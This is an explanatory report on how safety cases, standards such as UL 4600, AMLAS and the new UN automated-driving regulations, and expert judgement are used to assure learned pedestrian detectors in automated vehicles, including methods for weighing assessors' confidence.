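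UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case and gives a very long list of topics it must address, from sensor faults to maintenance to people who behave unpredictably. Some items are mandatory, while the maker can omit others if it gives a reason. The maker must also monitor safety performance indicators after release. The standard sets no pass mark for road safety and doesn't prescribe a technology. Its main benefit is that a team is less likely to forget something, and an assessor can point to a numbered item instead of arguing that a topic matters.

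| Document | What it mainly demands | What it leaves to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A process, with methods graded by integrity level | The ratings, the choice among methods and the reasons for any gap |
| ISO 21448 | A process, with an acceptance criterion and validation targets | The values and the methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A process for data, training and evaluation, and an assurance argument | The properties to measure and their targets |
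| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers a list of topics | How good the answer on each topic has to be |
| AMLAS | Activities and an argument pattern for each stage of development | The figures and the grounds for calling evidence sufficient |

None of these standards and regulations sets a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector. That is partly reasonable, because a universal figure would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others. But a standard could still prescribe how to derive and test the figure. At present, engineers have to choose those methods as well as the figure itself.

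### The verification step in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York guidance that SMIRK's developers followed. It gives the most explicit account of how to structure a safety argument for a learned component. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a template of linked claims with blanks for the project's details.

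The verification stage starts with the safety requirements for the learned component, the trained model, and verification data that the developers have not used. The team has to verify every requirement by testing, formal verification, or both. Testers work independently of the developers and look for cases, including unusual ones, in which the model might break a requirement. They record the results and log their work so that an assessor can see how they kept the verification data separate from development. If the model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage and may have to change the model, the data or the requirement.

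The team then completes the argument, whose top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements. A claim for each requirement supports the top claim, and test results or proofs support each of those claims. A test result also needs supporting claims, for example that the verification data is sufficient and that the test conditions are close enough to the conditions of use. A proof needs a claim that the formal property expresses the requirement.

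| Part of the argument | What AMLAS provides | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A demand for stated performance and robustness requirements | The number, such as 93% of pedestrians found |
| Method | At least one verification activity for each requirement | Which method suits the requirement, and whether one is enough |
| Verification data | A demand for relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | How many images, in which conditions, count as complete |
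| Result | A place for it in the argument | The confidence level, and what to do about uneven results |
| Conditions of the test | A demand to justify that results carry over to use | How much difference is tolerable |

Suppose the detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it finds 282 of the 300 in the verification data. That is 94%, so the team could record the result and claim success. But the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 96%, and an assessor who wants confidence that the true figure is above 93% would reject the claim. If the detector had found 2,820 of 3,000, the interval would be about 93.1% to 94.8%, and the same assessor might accept it. AMLAS allows the team to record either result, but it has no rule for choosing between the team's assessment and the assessor's.

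The larger test may still hide poor performance in some conditions. If 300 of the 3,000 pedestrians appear at dusk and the detector finds 240 of them, it finds 80% at dusk and nearly 96% at other times. Whether the detector passes depends on whether the requirement applies to each lighting condition or to the total. Unless the team settled this in the requirement before testing, it will be tempted to choose the reading that lets the detector pass.

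The pattern leaves these blanks because it has to work for both a pedestrian detector and a medical device. It also makes each missing figure visible, which an informal report might not. However, a completed argument can't gain credibility from AMLAS in the way that a level D program gains it from ISO 26262, because an assessor who learns only that a team followed the method still has to look at what the team wrote in the blanks.

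### The United Nations rules for automated driving

Regulators have adopted the same form of argument for whole vehicles. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules, adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, two parallel texts on automated driving systems. These systems perform the entire driving task within an operational design domain.

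They differ in legal force. Countries that join the UN's 1998 agreement on vehicle rules, including the United States and China, treat a global technical regulation as a template. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and gives written notice if it can't. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft, the law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into national rules. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan, and it will bind the countries that apply it.

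The draft regulation doesn't bind anyone yet. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait at about a month, which doesn't fit the six-month objection period.

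Both texts require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and to monitor its vehicles after release. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

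The regulation's requirements on driving are qualitative, and it sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Sidley quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", along with duties to detect relevant objects and to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions. For test coverage, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, adds that no single validation method is sufficient. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to combine methods but doesn't specify which combination is enough.

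This was deliberate. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the texts, explained in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An assessor of an automated driving system therefore has to read an argument, evaluate the test environments behind it, and decide whether to ask for more tests, whereas in a brake test the assessor only has to check that the stopping distance is short enough.

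The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation that the European Commission proposed in April 2026, under which the assessor may use the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case to choose the scenarios. The assessor can then test the weakest claims. But an assessor who relies only on the manufacturer's documents may miss the same situations as the manufacturer, such as a person lying in the road.

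### How careful is a careful driver?

Someone has to turn the comparison with a human driver into an acceptance criterion. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which a manufacturer explains how it determines and applies this concept. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the proposal allows approaches based on behaviour and approaches based on a reference driver, which is a model of how a good driver would react.

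The two can give different answers. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 23 metres, but one who reacts in one second needs nearly 27 metres and hits the child. An automated car that hits the child would fail against the 0.75-second driver and might pass against the one-second driver. An assessor who looks at behaviour would ask instead why the car was doing 50 km/h beside a row of parked cars. At 40 km/h, even the one-second driver would have stopped in about 19 metres.

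UK consultations have shown that the concept is unsettled. In the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the government proposes the same standard for authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. When an earlier government consulted on it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and many asked for a clearer definition. Participants in later public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, and they tended to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour, not statistics. The department argues that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, but this argument doesn't establish how much better. A comparison with average crash rates, like most of those for Waymo's fleet, therefore can't show by itself that a system meets the standard.

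According to the recitals of the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers have to supplement the performance tests with documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. A footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion, though a manufacturer may use other metrics if it can justify them.

By the 3/p rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, more than three times the distance Waymo had claimed by March 2026. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours at that speed, so the criterion is considerably stricter than the average. No manufacturer could confirm by driving that it meets the criterion before its first release. The criterion is still useful because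 an assessor can ask which parts of the safety case support it and which are assumptions.

Some people object to letting manufacturers propose the level of safety. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, commented on a draft of the EU rules that regulators should set acceptable levels and manufacturers should demonstrate compliance. ETSC acknowledged that authorities would have to approve any criteria a manufacturer proposed, but wanted the provision changed as a matter of principle. *Public perceptions on safety automated vehicles*, the research behind the UK workshops, found a similar preference among the public. The objection is strong when applied to the target, but weaker when applied to the choice of measures and methods, because manufacturers often know most about how their system fails.

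### Guidance on what "sufficient" means

Regulators are preparing a guidance and interpretation document for both UN texts, which could in principle turn their general demands into agreed methods. According to the September 2026 session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the drafting forum planned to submit the document to WP.29 informally in November 2026, and then for possible adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists a version dated 13 November 2026, which covers topics including evidence, test environments and the structure of the safety case. An earlier draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, added explanations and examples but no new obligations.

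A small change during the drafting shows how hard it is to go further. A paragraph of the draft regulation calls for sufficient tests of the fall-back response, which is what the system does when it can't continue driving normally. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed a simpler explanation of "sufficient". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the new wording refers to the scope of the tests and encourages the manufacturer to justify which scenarios it chose and how many. It drops references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

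The change has some merit because the right number of scenarios depends on the vehicle and its domain, and a fixed sample size might give false reassurance if the scenarios were nearly identical. But with a statistical method, an assessor can at least estimate how large a failure rate the tests could have missed. Under the proposed wording, one manufacturer could justify 50 scenarios and another 500, and the assessor could compare only their reasons.

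At the start of October 2026, the Commission said that how to generate evidence and how to test a safety case's suitability still need further consideration. Japan proposed examining systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, because these systems are black boxes, which makes their decisions hard to inspect and their accidents hard to investigate. A new workshop on implementation first met on 15 October, and regulators have set up a task force to exchange information about scenarios. If authorities publish which scenarios they required and why, later assessors will have precedents from which something like an agreed set of methods could develop.

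China has chosen more prescriptive rules. In January 2026 its representative told the drafting forum that the national rules build on the global text with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. Detailed provisions reduce the assessor's freedom, but manufacturers can optimise for them, so a detector can do well in the prescribed scenarios and badly in slightly different ones.

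### Aircraft and the EU AI Act

EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing a joint aviation standard for learned functions, ED-324/ARP6983. Target publication dates have included June and December 2026, and publication remains unconfirmed. The drafts describe a process for functions that developers train before release and then freeze. Developers define the operational design domain, set requirements for the data, train and verify the model, and show that the version installed in the aircraft keeps the properties of the version they verified. As in earlier aviation standards, the requirements are stricter when a failure would be more severe. The process restores some of the traceability that Vidot and colleagues found missing, since an assessor can follow a requirement to the data that is meant to express it. It doesn't provide a way to tell when the data is complete, and in 2024 the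 MLEAP project found no mature method for that.

The EU AI Act is more general. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and providers to declare the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* counts many driving components as high-risk under the Act. But cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so the Act doesn't apply these duties to them directly. The European Commission only has to take the duties into account when it makes rules under those laws. For other high-risk systems, harmonised standards are supposed to explain what "appropriate" means, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. Until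 the standards exist, a provider has to defend its own interpretation of "appropriate".

### Agreement on the form of the argument

Some engineers and regulators regard this as real progress, with good reason. A few years ago, a manufacturer of a driverless car might not have known whether an authority wanted test kilometres, a simulation report or a description of its processes. Authorities in Europe, Asia and North America now broadly expect a safety case that covers the operational design domain, the hazards, the test environments and monitoring in service. An assessor who rejects a safety case can point to the claim that fails. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) write that regulation can be made concrete either by prescribing metrics and checklists or by precisely defining terms such as "safety" and "risk". If different countries use the same terms, their engineers can at least find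 out where they disagree.

Sceptics reply that a manufacturer can satisfy every formal demand and still have a weak argument, because the assessor decides whether the argument is sufficient. This problem is more serious under the UN system than it would be within one country. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* points out that, under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating jurisdiction can be sold in another without further approval. If two authorities would judge the same safety case differently, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the more lenient one. The regulation requires authorities that grant approvals to be competent. When Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether this requirement also applied to authorities that receive approvals, the UK's representative said that it did not. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how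 far competent assessors agree, which is an empirical question.

The sceptics are right that compliance is currently weak evidence about the risk of a learned function. For conventional software, an assessor can infer something about the risk from a team's compliance with ISO 26262, because earlier software developed that way has a track record. For a learned function, compliance shows that the team has stated its claims, collected evidence and persuaded an assessor, but it shows little about the miss rate beyond what that evidence shows.

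The monitoring duties are the most likely way for this to change. If manufacturers report crashes and serious failures consistently, regulators could eventually compare approved systems and see whether those with stronger safety cases caused less harm. That would begin to build the track record needed to support the inference from compliance. It would take years, and the results would at first apply to whole vehicles, not to their pedestrian detectors. Regulators would also have to show that the record of earlier versions of a network still applies to the current one.

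## What expert judgement adds and how reliable it is

Standards leave parts of a safety argument to expert judgement. SMIRK's developers, for example, had to judge that 25 of 2,430 possible test combinations were enough. *SCAV'18* (2018), the report of a workshop on the safe control of autonomous vehicles, observes that assurance cases typically represent the judgements of expert committees about the most probable effects of safety measures. The value of such a case therefore depends on what the experts are judging and whether anyone can judge it well.

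### Where judgement enters the detector's argument

| Decision | What someone has to judge | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions to test | Whether dark clothing, glare or pushchairs make misses more likely | A fact |
| Which metric to use | How strongly good recall per sequence supports the claim that the car avoids collisions | Strength of evidence |
| What threshold to set | How often drivers will brake in time, and how many collisions are tolerable | A fact, and what risk to accept |
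| Whether the data are representative | Whether the people in the test images are enough like the people on the road for the result to carry over | A fact, and strength of evidence |
| Whether the whole argument suffices | Whether the results together justify the claim, and whether the remaining doubt is tolerable | Strength of evidence, and what risk to accept |

An expert's judgement about a fact can in principle be checked. For example, an engineer who has spent years studying pedestrians that networks failed to detect can often guess which images a network will get wrong, and the team can test the guess the same day. A judgement about how well a test set supports a claim is harder to check, because no instrument measures that support. But experts can give reasons that other experts can examine, and over many projects one could track how often claims they had called well supported turned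 out to be false.

Expertise helps much less with deciding what risk to accept. A perception engineer may know better than anyone what would have to be given up to meet a stricter limit, but pedestrians have at least as good a claim to be heard on whether to make that trade-off.

A verdict alone doesn't show how confident an assessor is or how much confidence they require. Suppose three assessors read the same safety case. The first is 90% confident that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 500, considers that enough, and accepts the case. The second is equally confident but wants 99% before the public is exposed to the system, and rejects it. The third would accept 90% but is only 60% confident, and also rejects it. A better explanation of how the team sampled its images might persuade the third assessor, but it would do little for the second, who already agrees with the first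 about the evidence. If assessors recorded both their confidence and the confidence they require, the team would know whether a rejection came from doubts about the evidence or from a higher threshold.

Many smaller judgements concern the links between claims. Engineers usually draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for claims and evidence and arrows for support. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) lists what this notation leaves experts to decide: whether a claim needs all of its sub-claims or only one, how far an assumption affects a claim, what to do about conflicting evidence, and how to combine pieces of support that may depend on one another.

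*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how many such decisions a user would have to make with three methods that express confidence in an argument numerically. For an argument with about 350 elements, close to the average of the six published arguments used in the paper, the estimate is between 390 and 735 decisions, even if software filled in the routine ones. These figures come from a model with assumed inputs, not from observing reviewers. No review board will debate even 390 decisions individually, so most of them will rest on one person's opinion.

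### Asking experts in a structured way

If a team asks experts in a meeting, the answer may depend on who speaks first or who is most senior. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for reducing these effects.

A facilitator begins by writing a question that has a definite answer, such as how many pedestrians the detector would miss until it was too late to brake, in 10,000 encounters at dusk within the operational design domain. Asking whether the detector works well at dusk would be too vague. The facilitator then picks experts with different backgrounds, gives them all the same material and shows them how to express uncertainty.

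Each expert answers alone, giving three numbers chosen so that the true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the highest. An expert might answer 5, 20 and 80. In many versions the experts then explain their reasons to each other and may revise their numbers. The facilitator combines the answers and keeps a record of each expert's numbers and reasons, including those of anyone who disagreed.

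The simplest way to combine them is to give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge well. They also answer a set of calibration questions, to which the facilitator knows the answers and they don't. If an expert's ranges are accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. Two invented experts answer ten such questions:

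| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the lowest and the middle number | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and the highest number | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the highest number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Expert B is overconfident, because six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. Cooke's method measures the mismatch by comparing the observed shares s with the expected shares p:

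I(s, p) = sum of s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four intervals

If an expert's ranges are accurate, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. 2N × I(s, p) is about 0.89 for A and about 15 for B, which gives calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.002 respectively.

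An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would get about 230 times as much weight as B. Analysts can also ignore experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off, which would probably exclude B. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

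There is reasonable evidence that the weighting helps. In 2017, Colson and Cooke re-analysed 33 studies that had used the method, calculating the weights from some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies, on a measure that combines accuracy with narrowness. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and the answers combined with Cooke's weights were somewhat less well calibrated on the held-back questions than the equally weighted ones. In a safety argument, a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, which is a reason to calculate both sets of answers and compare them.

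### Calibration questions for a new detector

Cooke's method requires questions similar to the one the team wants answered, and a new kind of function has hardly any failure history to base them on. A team building a pedestrian detector can still get such questions from several sources.

A developer can base questions for testing its experts on earlier versions of its own detector. The facilitator might ask how many of 500 pedestrians at dusk the previous version missed, provided that the experts haven't seen the test report. Published results for other detectors would also work. For example, Herd, Kelly and Trapp found that a current detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, and experts who haven't read that result could be asked to estimate it. Traffic studies could supply questions about the environment, such as how often people step into the road outside a school.

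Upcoming test campaigns are probably the best source of questions for checking the experts' accuracy. The experts predict the results before each campaign, and within weeks the team knows how accurate the predictions were. The experts could even estimate how many previously unrecorded triggering conditions will turn up in the next 10,000 kilometres of test driving.

All of these questions are limited to failures common enough to count, such as miss rates of 1% or 20%, while the safety case may depend on a rate of one in 10,000. An expert who has learned from thousands of ordinary misses may know little about the rare ones, which can have different causes. Good scores would then show only that the expert is well calibrated about ordinary misses, and someone would still have to judge how far this carries over to rare ones.

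The method can also help only with questions that have a true answer, such as how often drivers will brake in time. It can't calibrate anyone's judgement of whether a safety case suffices, because nobody can look up the right answer afterwards, and it can't help decide how many collisions are tolerable.

### Whether assessors agree

In practice, people who judge safety cases seldom use methods this formal. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 relied on review. Twelve also used defeaters, which are explicitly stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Nine named subjectivity as a barrier to using methods for assessing confidence. The researchers interviewed people they could conveniently reach, so the proportions may not hold across the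 industry. The interviews are good evidence of how practitioners become confident, but they didn't test whether that confidence was justified or whether two reviewers of the same case would have agreed.

The German project ExamAI discussed that last question for machinery such as mobile factory robots. It proposed assurance cases in place of tables of methods graded by integrity level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) summarises the discussions, which included a workshop with experts from industry, statutory accident insurers, and work safety and standards bodies. Adler and Klaes write that different auditors would ideally always reach the same result for the same assurance case. They treat this as an open problem because there are no objective criteria for accepting a case. A British framework they examined prescribes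 how to carry out an assessment but doesn't define the conditions for acceptance.

Adler and Klaes suggest that agreed top-level claims could serve as such criteria. For a learned model, the two claims would be that the team has reduced the probabilities of critical failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probabilities meet their targets. Auditors would then at least look for the same things, though they could still disagree about what is reasonably practicable and whether the tests show that the targets have been met.

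They also report that people with a strong background in both safety assurance and data science are extremely rare. This makes it harder to check whether auditors agree, because a company that struggles to find one qualified auditor is unlikely to pay a second to repeat the work.

ExamAI did not measure how often auditors agree, and there are few controlled studies of agreement between safety-case reviewers. No published experiment seems to have given the same safety case for a learned function to several independent assessors and compared their verdicts. Evidence is also lacking beyond reviewing, and Habli (2020), in *Safety Cases*, calls for research into whether and when safety cases meet their intended needs, and what happens when the process goes badly.

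The closest available figures on agreement between assessors come from a neighbouring field, AI security. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written scoring guide to rate the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 when a two-level difference counted twice as much as a one-level difference, and 0.73 when it counted four times as much.

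Those figures count as moderate to substantial agreement, but they would be less reassuring if a verdict depended on them. If a control had to reach level 2 to pass, two raters who gave it a 1 and a 2 would disagree about whether it passed. The sample is also very small. Even if the 30 ratings were independent, the 95% interval for exact agreement would run from about 42% to 75%, and the ratings came from only two sets of material. Rating one control is also a much narrower task than judging a whole safety argument, so reviewers of safety cases may well agree less often.

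The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the percentages. The assessors mostly differed where a document described a control but they had no evidence they could inspect that it was in force, for example a security scan that might or might not block a release. The equivalent in a detector's safety case would be a statement that the team had checked the labels, without a log of which labels it checked and how many it changed. Asking for the log is an easy way to remove some of the disagreement. In the security study, unclear cases received the lower score, and safety assessors could adopt the same rule.

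A good experiment on safety cases would have to measure accuracy as well as agreement, because assessors can agree with one another while all overlooking the same flaw. Researchers could plant known flaws in a case, such as a test set that includes people who also appear in the training data, and count how many each assessor finds.

### Authors who look for confirmation

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved and set out to show that it is safe. Critics say this leads them to look for supporting evidence and stop once they have found some. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, claims that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

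The best-documented example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), gave the cause as fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry Haddon-Cave led, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

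The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the same passage, the blame falls on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this have little reason to search for new hazards and are likely to treat the safety case as a record of what they already know.

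The Nimrod case is limited evidence of confirmation bias. The review also blames incompetence and cynicism, which would have spoiled any kind of safety document, and one disaster can't show how common the problem is. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any such psychological effect would occur equally in certification regimes that don't use the term "safety case". The objection is a fair defence of safety cases against the alternatives, but it gives no reason to trust the judgements made in either.

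A new pedestrian detector does not have a 30-year service record, but a team can still come to think it is safe because it achieved 99.86% recall on the test set, because it has been used for several million kilometres without an accident, or because the team has a launch date to meet.

Independent review is the standard remedy, and it brings in people with less at stake. But appointing an independent adviser is not enough, as the Nimrod case shows. Reviewers need the time, data and authority to look for problems the safety case leaves out. They can also check each other, as two members of the review team did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

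Another remedy is to have people argue that the system is unsafe. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes how BlackBerry QNX tried this with its operating system for safety-critical products. The company had prepared safety cases for the product in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and each had satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, it asked its engineers to list every reason to think the system unsafe and then tried to eliminate each one. This revealed more than twenty problems that the earlier cases and audits had missed. Some took so long to fix that the company sent its certification body thirteen requests for temporary concessions.

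Much of the difference came from how the company asked its questions. Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. When the company asked whether they followed this process, they said yes, and a spot check supported this. When it asked whether they could think of a time when someone hadn't, some said that people didn't always publish new results after revising a change. They had been uneasy about this for some time but had never had an occasion to mention it.

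This is a company's own account, with no comparison group, and another careful review of the product might have found some of the problems whatever method it used. But each of those problems had remained through at least one successful audit, which matters when an assessor's approval is the main evidence that a case suffices.

The team behind a detector could borrow the approach by asking "Which people in this town would our test set never show?" instead of "Is our test set representative?" An assessor could go further and write a short argument that the detector is *unsafe*, then see whether the team's evidence defeats it. But these techniques mostly bring out doubts that somebody already has or can imagine. QNX's programmers knew about the skipped checks, whereas a network may have trouble with people carrying umbrellas without anyone knowing.

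If a team writes down why it considered 25 test scenarios enough, a later reviewer can check that reason against what has happened since. A reviewer who finds only a signature has to start again, perhaps after the original expert has left the company.

### Judgement without feedback

All engineering depends on expert judgement. An engineer designing a bridge has to judge how heavy lorries will be in fifty years and whether soil samples from six boreholes represent the ground between them. No formula removes the need for such judgements, so it would be unfair to reject a detector's safety case merely because it contains some.

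The claim doesn't show that all expert judgement is equally trustworthy. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. Weather forecasters are a standard example, because they find out the next day whether it rained. Bridge engineers get slower feedback, but they have well-tested physical theory, large safety margins and a long record of investigated failures. Machine learning, by contrast, is changing so fast that Dong and colleagues see no fixed answers yet on how to derive safety requirements for it.

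Experts on learned perception get excellent feedback on common errors but very little on the rare ones that decide whether a system is safe enough. Suppose an assessor judges that a detector's missed pedestrians will cause no more than one collision per 50 million kilometres and approves it for a fleet that drives 10 million kilometres a year. If the detector just meets that limit, there is an 82% chance of no such collision in the first year. If it is five times worse, there is still a 37% chance. The assessor could therefore approve a detector that is far too dangerous, see no such collisions in the first year and become more confident in that judgement. By the time there have been enough collisions to show a clear pattern, the maker will probably have retrained the network several times.

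Expert judgement deserves more weight when experts have been able to find out whether similar judgements were right. An experienced engineer's opinion that low sun will cause missed detections deserves weight because the engineer has seen it happen and a test can confirm it. The same engineer's opinion that a list of 200 triggering conditions omits nothing important deserves less, because hardly anyone has had the chance to learn how often such opinions are wrong.

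Assessors could create some of the missing feedback. When they approve a detector, they could write down how many misses, false alarms and new triggering conditions they expect the maker's monitoring to find in the first year, with a range for each. A year later, anyone could score these predictions the way Cooke's calibration questions are scored. The scores would reveal little about the rarest failures, but after a few dozen approvals a regulator would have some evidence of whose judgement to rely on.

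## How doubt about evidence reaches the conclusion

An assessor may think a test set shows too few people at dusk. This doubt concerns one item of evidence near the bottom of the safety case, but the decision to release the car depends on the claim at the top, which may be several steps of reasoning away. Some engineers trace the doubt's effect in words, by attaching it to the part of the argument it affects. Others calculate a confidence value for each claim and use it to calculate confidence in the claims above.

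### A separate argument about confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed writing two arguments instead of one. The safety argument links claims to evidence to explain why the system is safe. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust those links. Hawkins and colleagues thought that mixing the two obscured the purpose of each and led people writing safety arguments to add unnecessary evidence.

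The safety argument and the confidence argument connect at marked places called assurance claim points. For example, a safety argument may rest on the claim that the team has dealt with every hazard. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* explains that a confidence argument then has to give reasons to believe the team has identified every hazard.

Doubt about a claim can concern its context (the definitions and assumptions that frame it), the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Burton and Herd give examples of all three for pedestrian recognition. One claim is that out-of-distribution detection, which flags images unlike the training data, limits the effect of the pedestrian detector's remaining weaknesses. The table sorts their doubts about this claim into the three types.

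| Where the doubt attaches | What the argument takes for granted | Reason for doubt | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The team can define an unfamiliar image | Nobody has a complete definition of a familiar one | Requiring the car to detect all obstacles; restricting the environment; collecting more observations in operation |
| Evidence | Tests show how well the component flags unfamiliar images | Such images are rare and hard to define | Dedicated tests, including synthetic and altered images |
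| Inference | Flagging unfamiliar images prevents dangerous failures | Something else may cause most of the misses | Safety analysis, with experiments on how often unfamiliar images occur and lead to errors |

If one piece of evidence is bad, the remaining evidence may still be enough to support the claim. If the inference is bad, the claim doesn't follow even when the component passes every test. Bad context usually does the most damage, because many claims can depend on it. Burton and Herd point out that misunderstanding what the whole system requires of the detector would undermine every claim about the detector's specification.

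Doubt can also spread from one branch of the argument to another. The team can't define an unfamiliar image because of a gap in another branch, where it claims to have described the detector's possible inputs well enough. The two claims are far apart on a diagram, and a reviewer who checks one branch at a time could accept the component's test results without noticing that they depend on a description another reviewer has rejected.

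At each assurance claim point, the team must give grounds for believing the assertion, list the known gaps (assurance deficits), and explain why the remaining ones are tolerable. Suppose the evidence is a recall figure from 3,000 images. The grounds might be that two people labelled every image independently. A deficit might be that no image shows snow, and the team might call this tolerable because the car does not run in snow.

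An assessor can doubt that explanation too and ask how the car knows that it is snowing. Burton and Herd acknowledge that such questions could in theory go on for ever. In practice the questions stop when the assessor is satisfied. A confidence argument therefore still ends in somebody's judgement, but the assessor can see what that judgement is about.

### Doubts that have to be answered

A confidence argument can be one-sided if its writers list only the gaps they know how to explain. A method called Assurance 2.0 therefore requires a search for defeaters. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI developed the method and describe its current form in a technical report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025).

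Suppose a team claims that its detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians at dusk, and a reviewer writes the defeater "all the dusk images come from one town". The team might collect images in three other towns and show that the result holds there. This defeats the defeater, unless the reviewer finds a reason to doubt the new images too. The team could also narrow the claim to the one town, or accept the doubt and show that the resulting risk is negligible.

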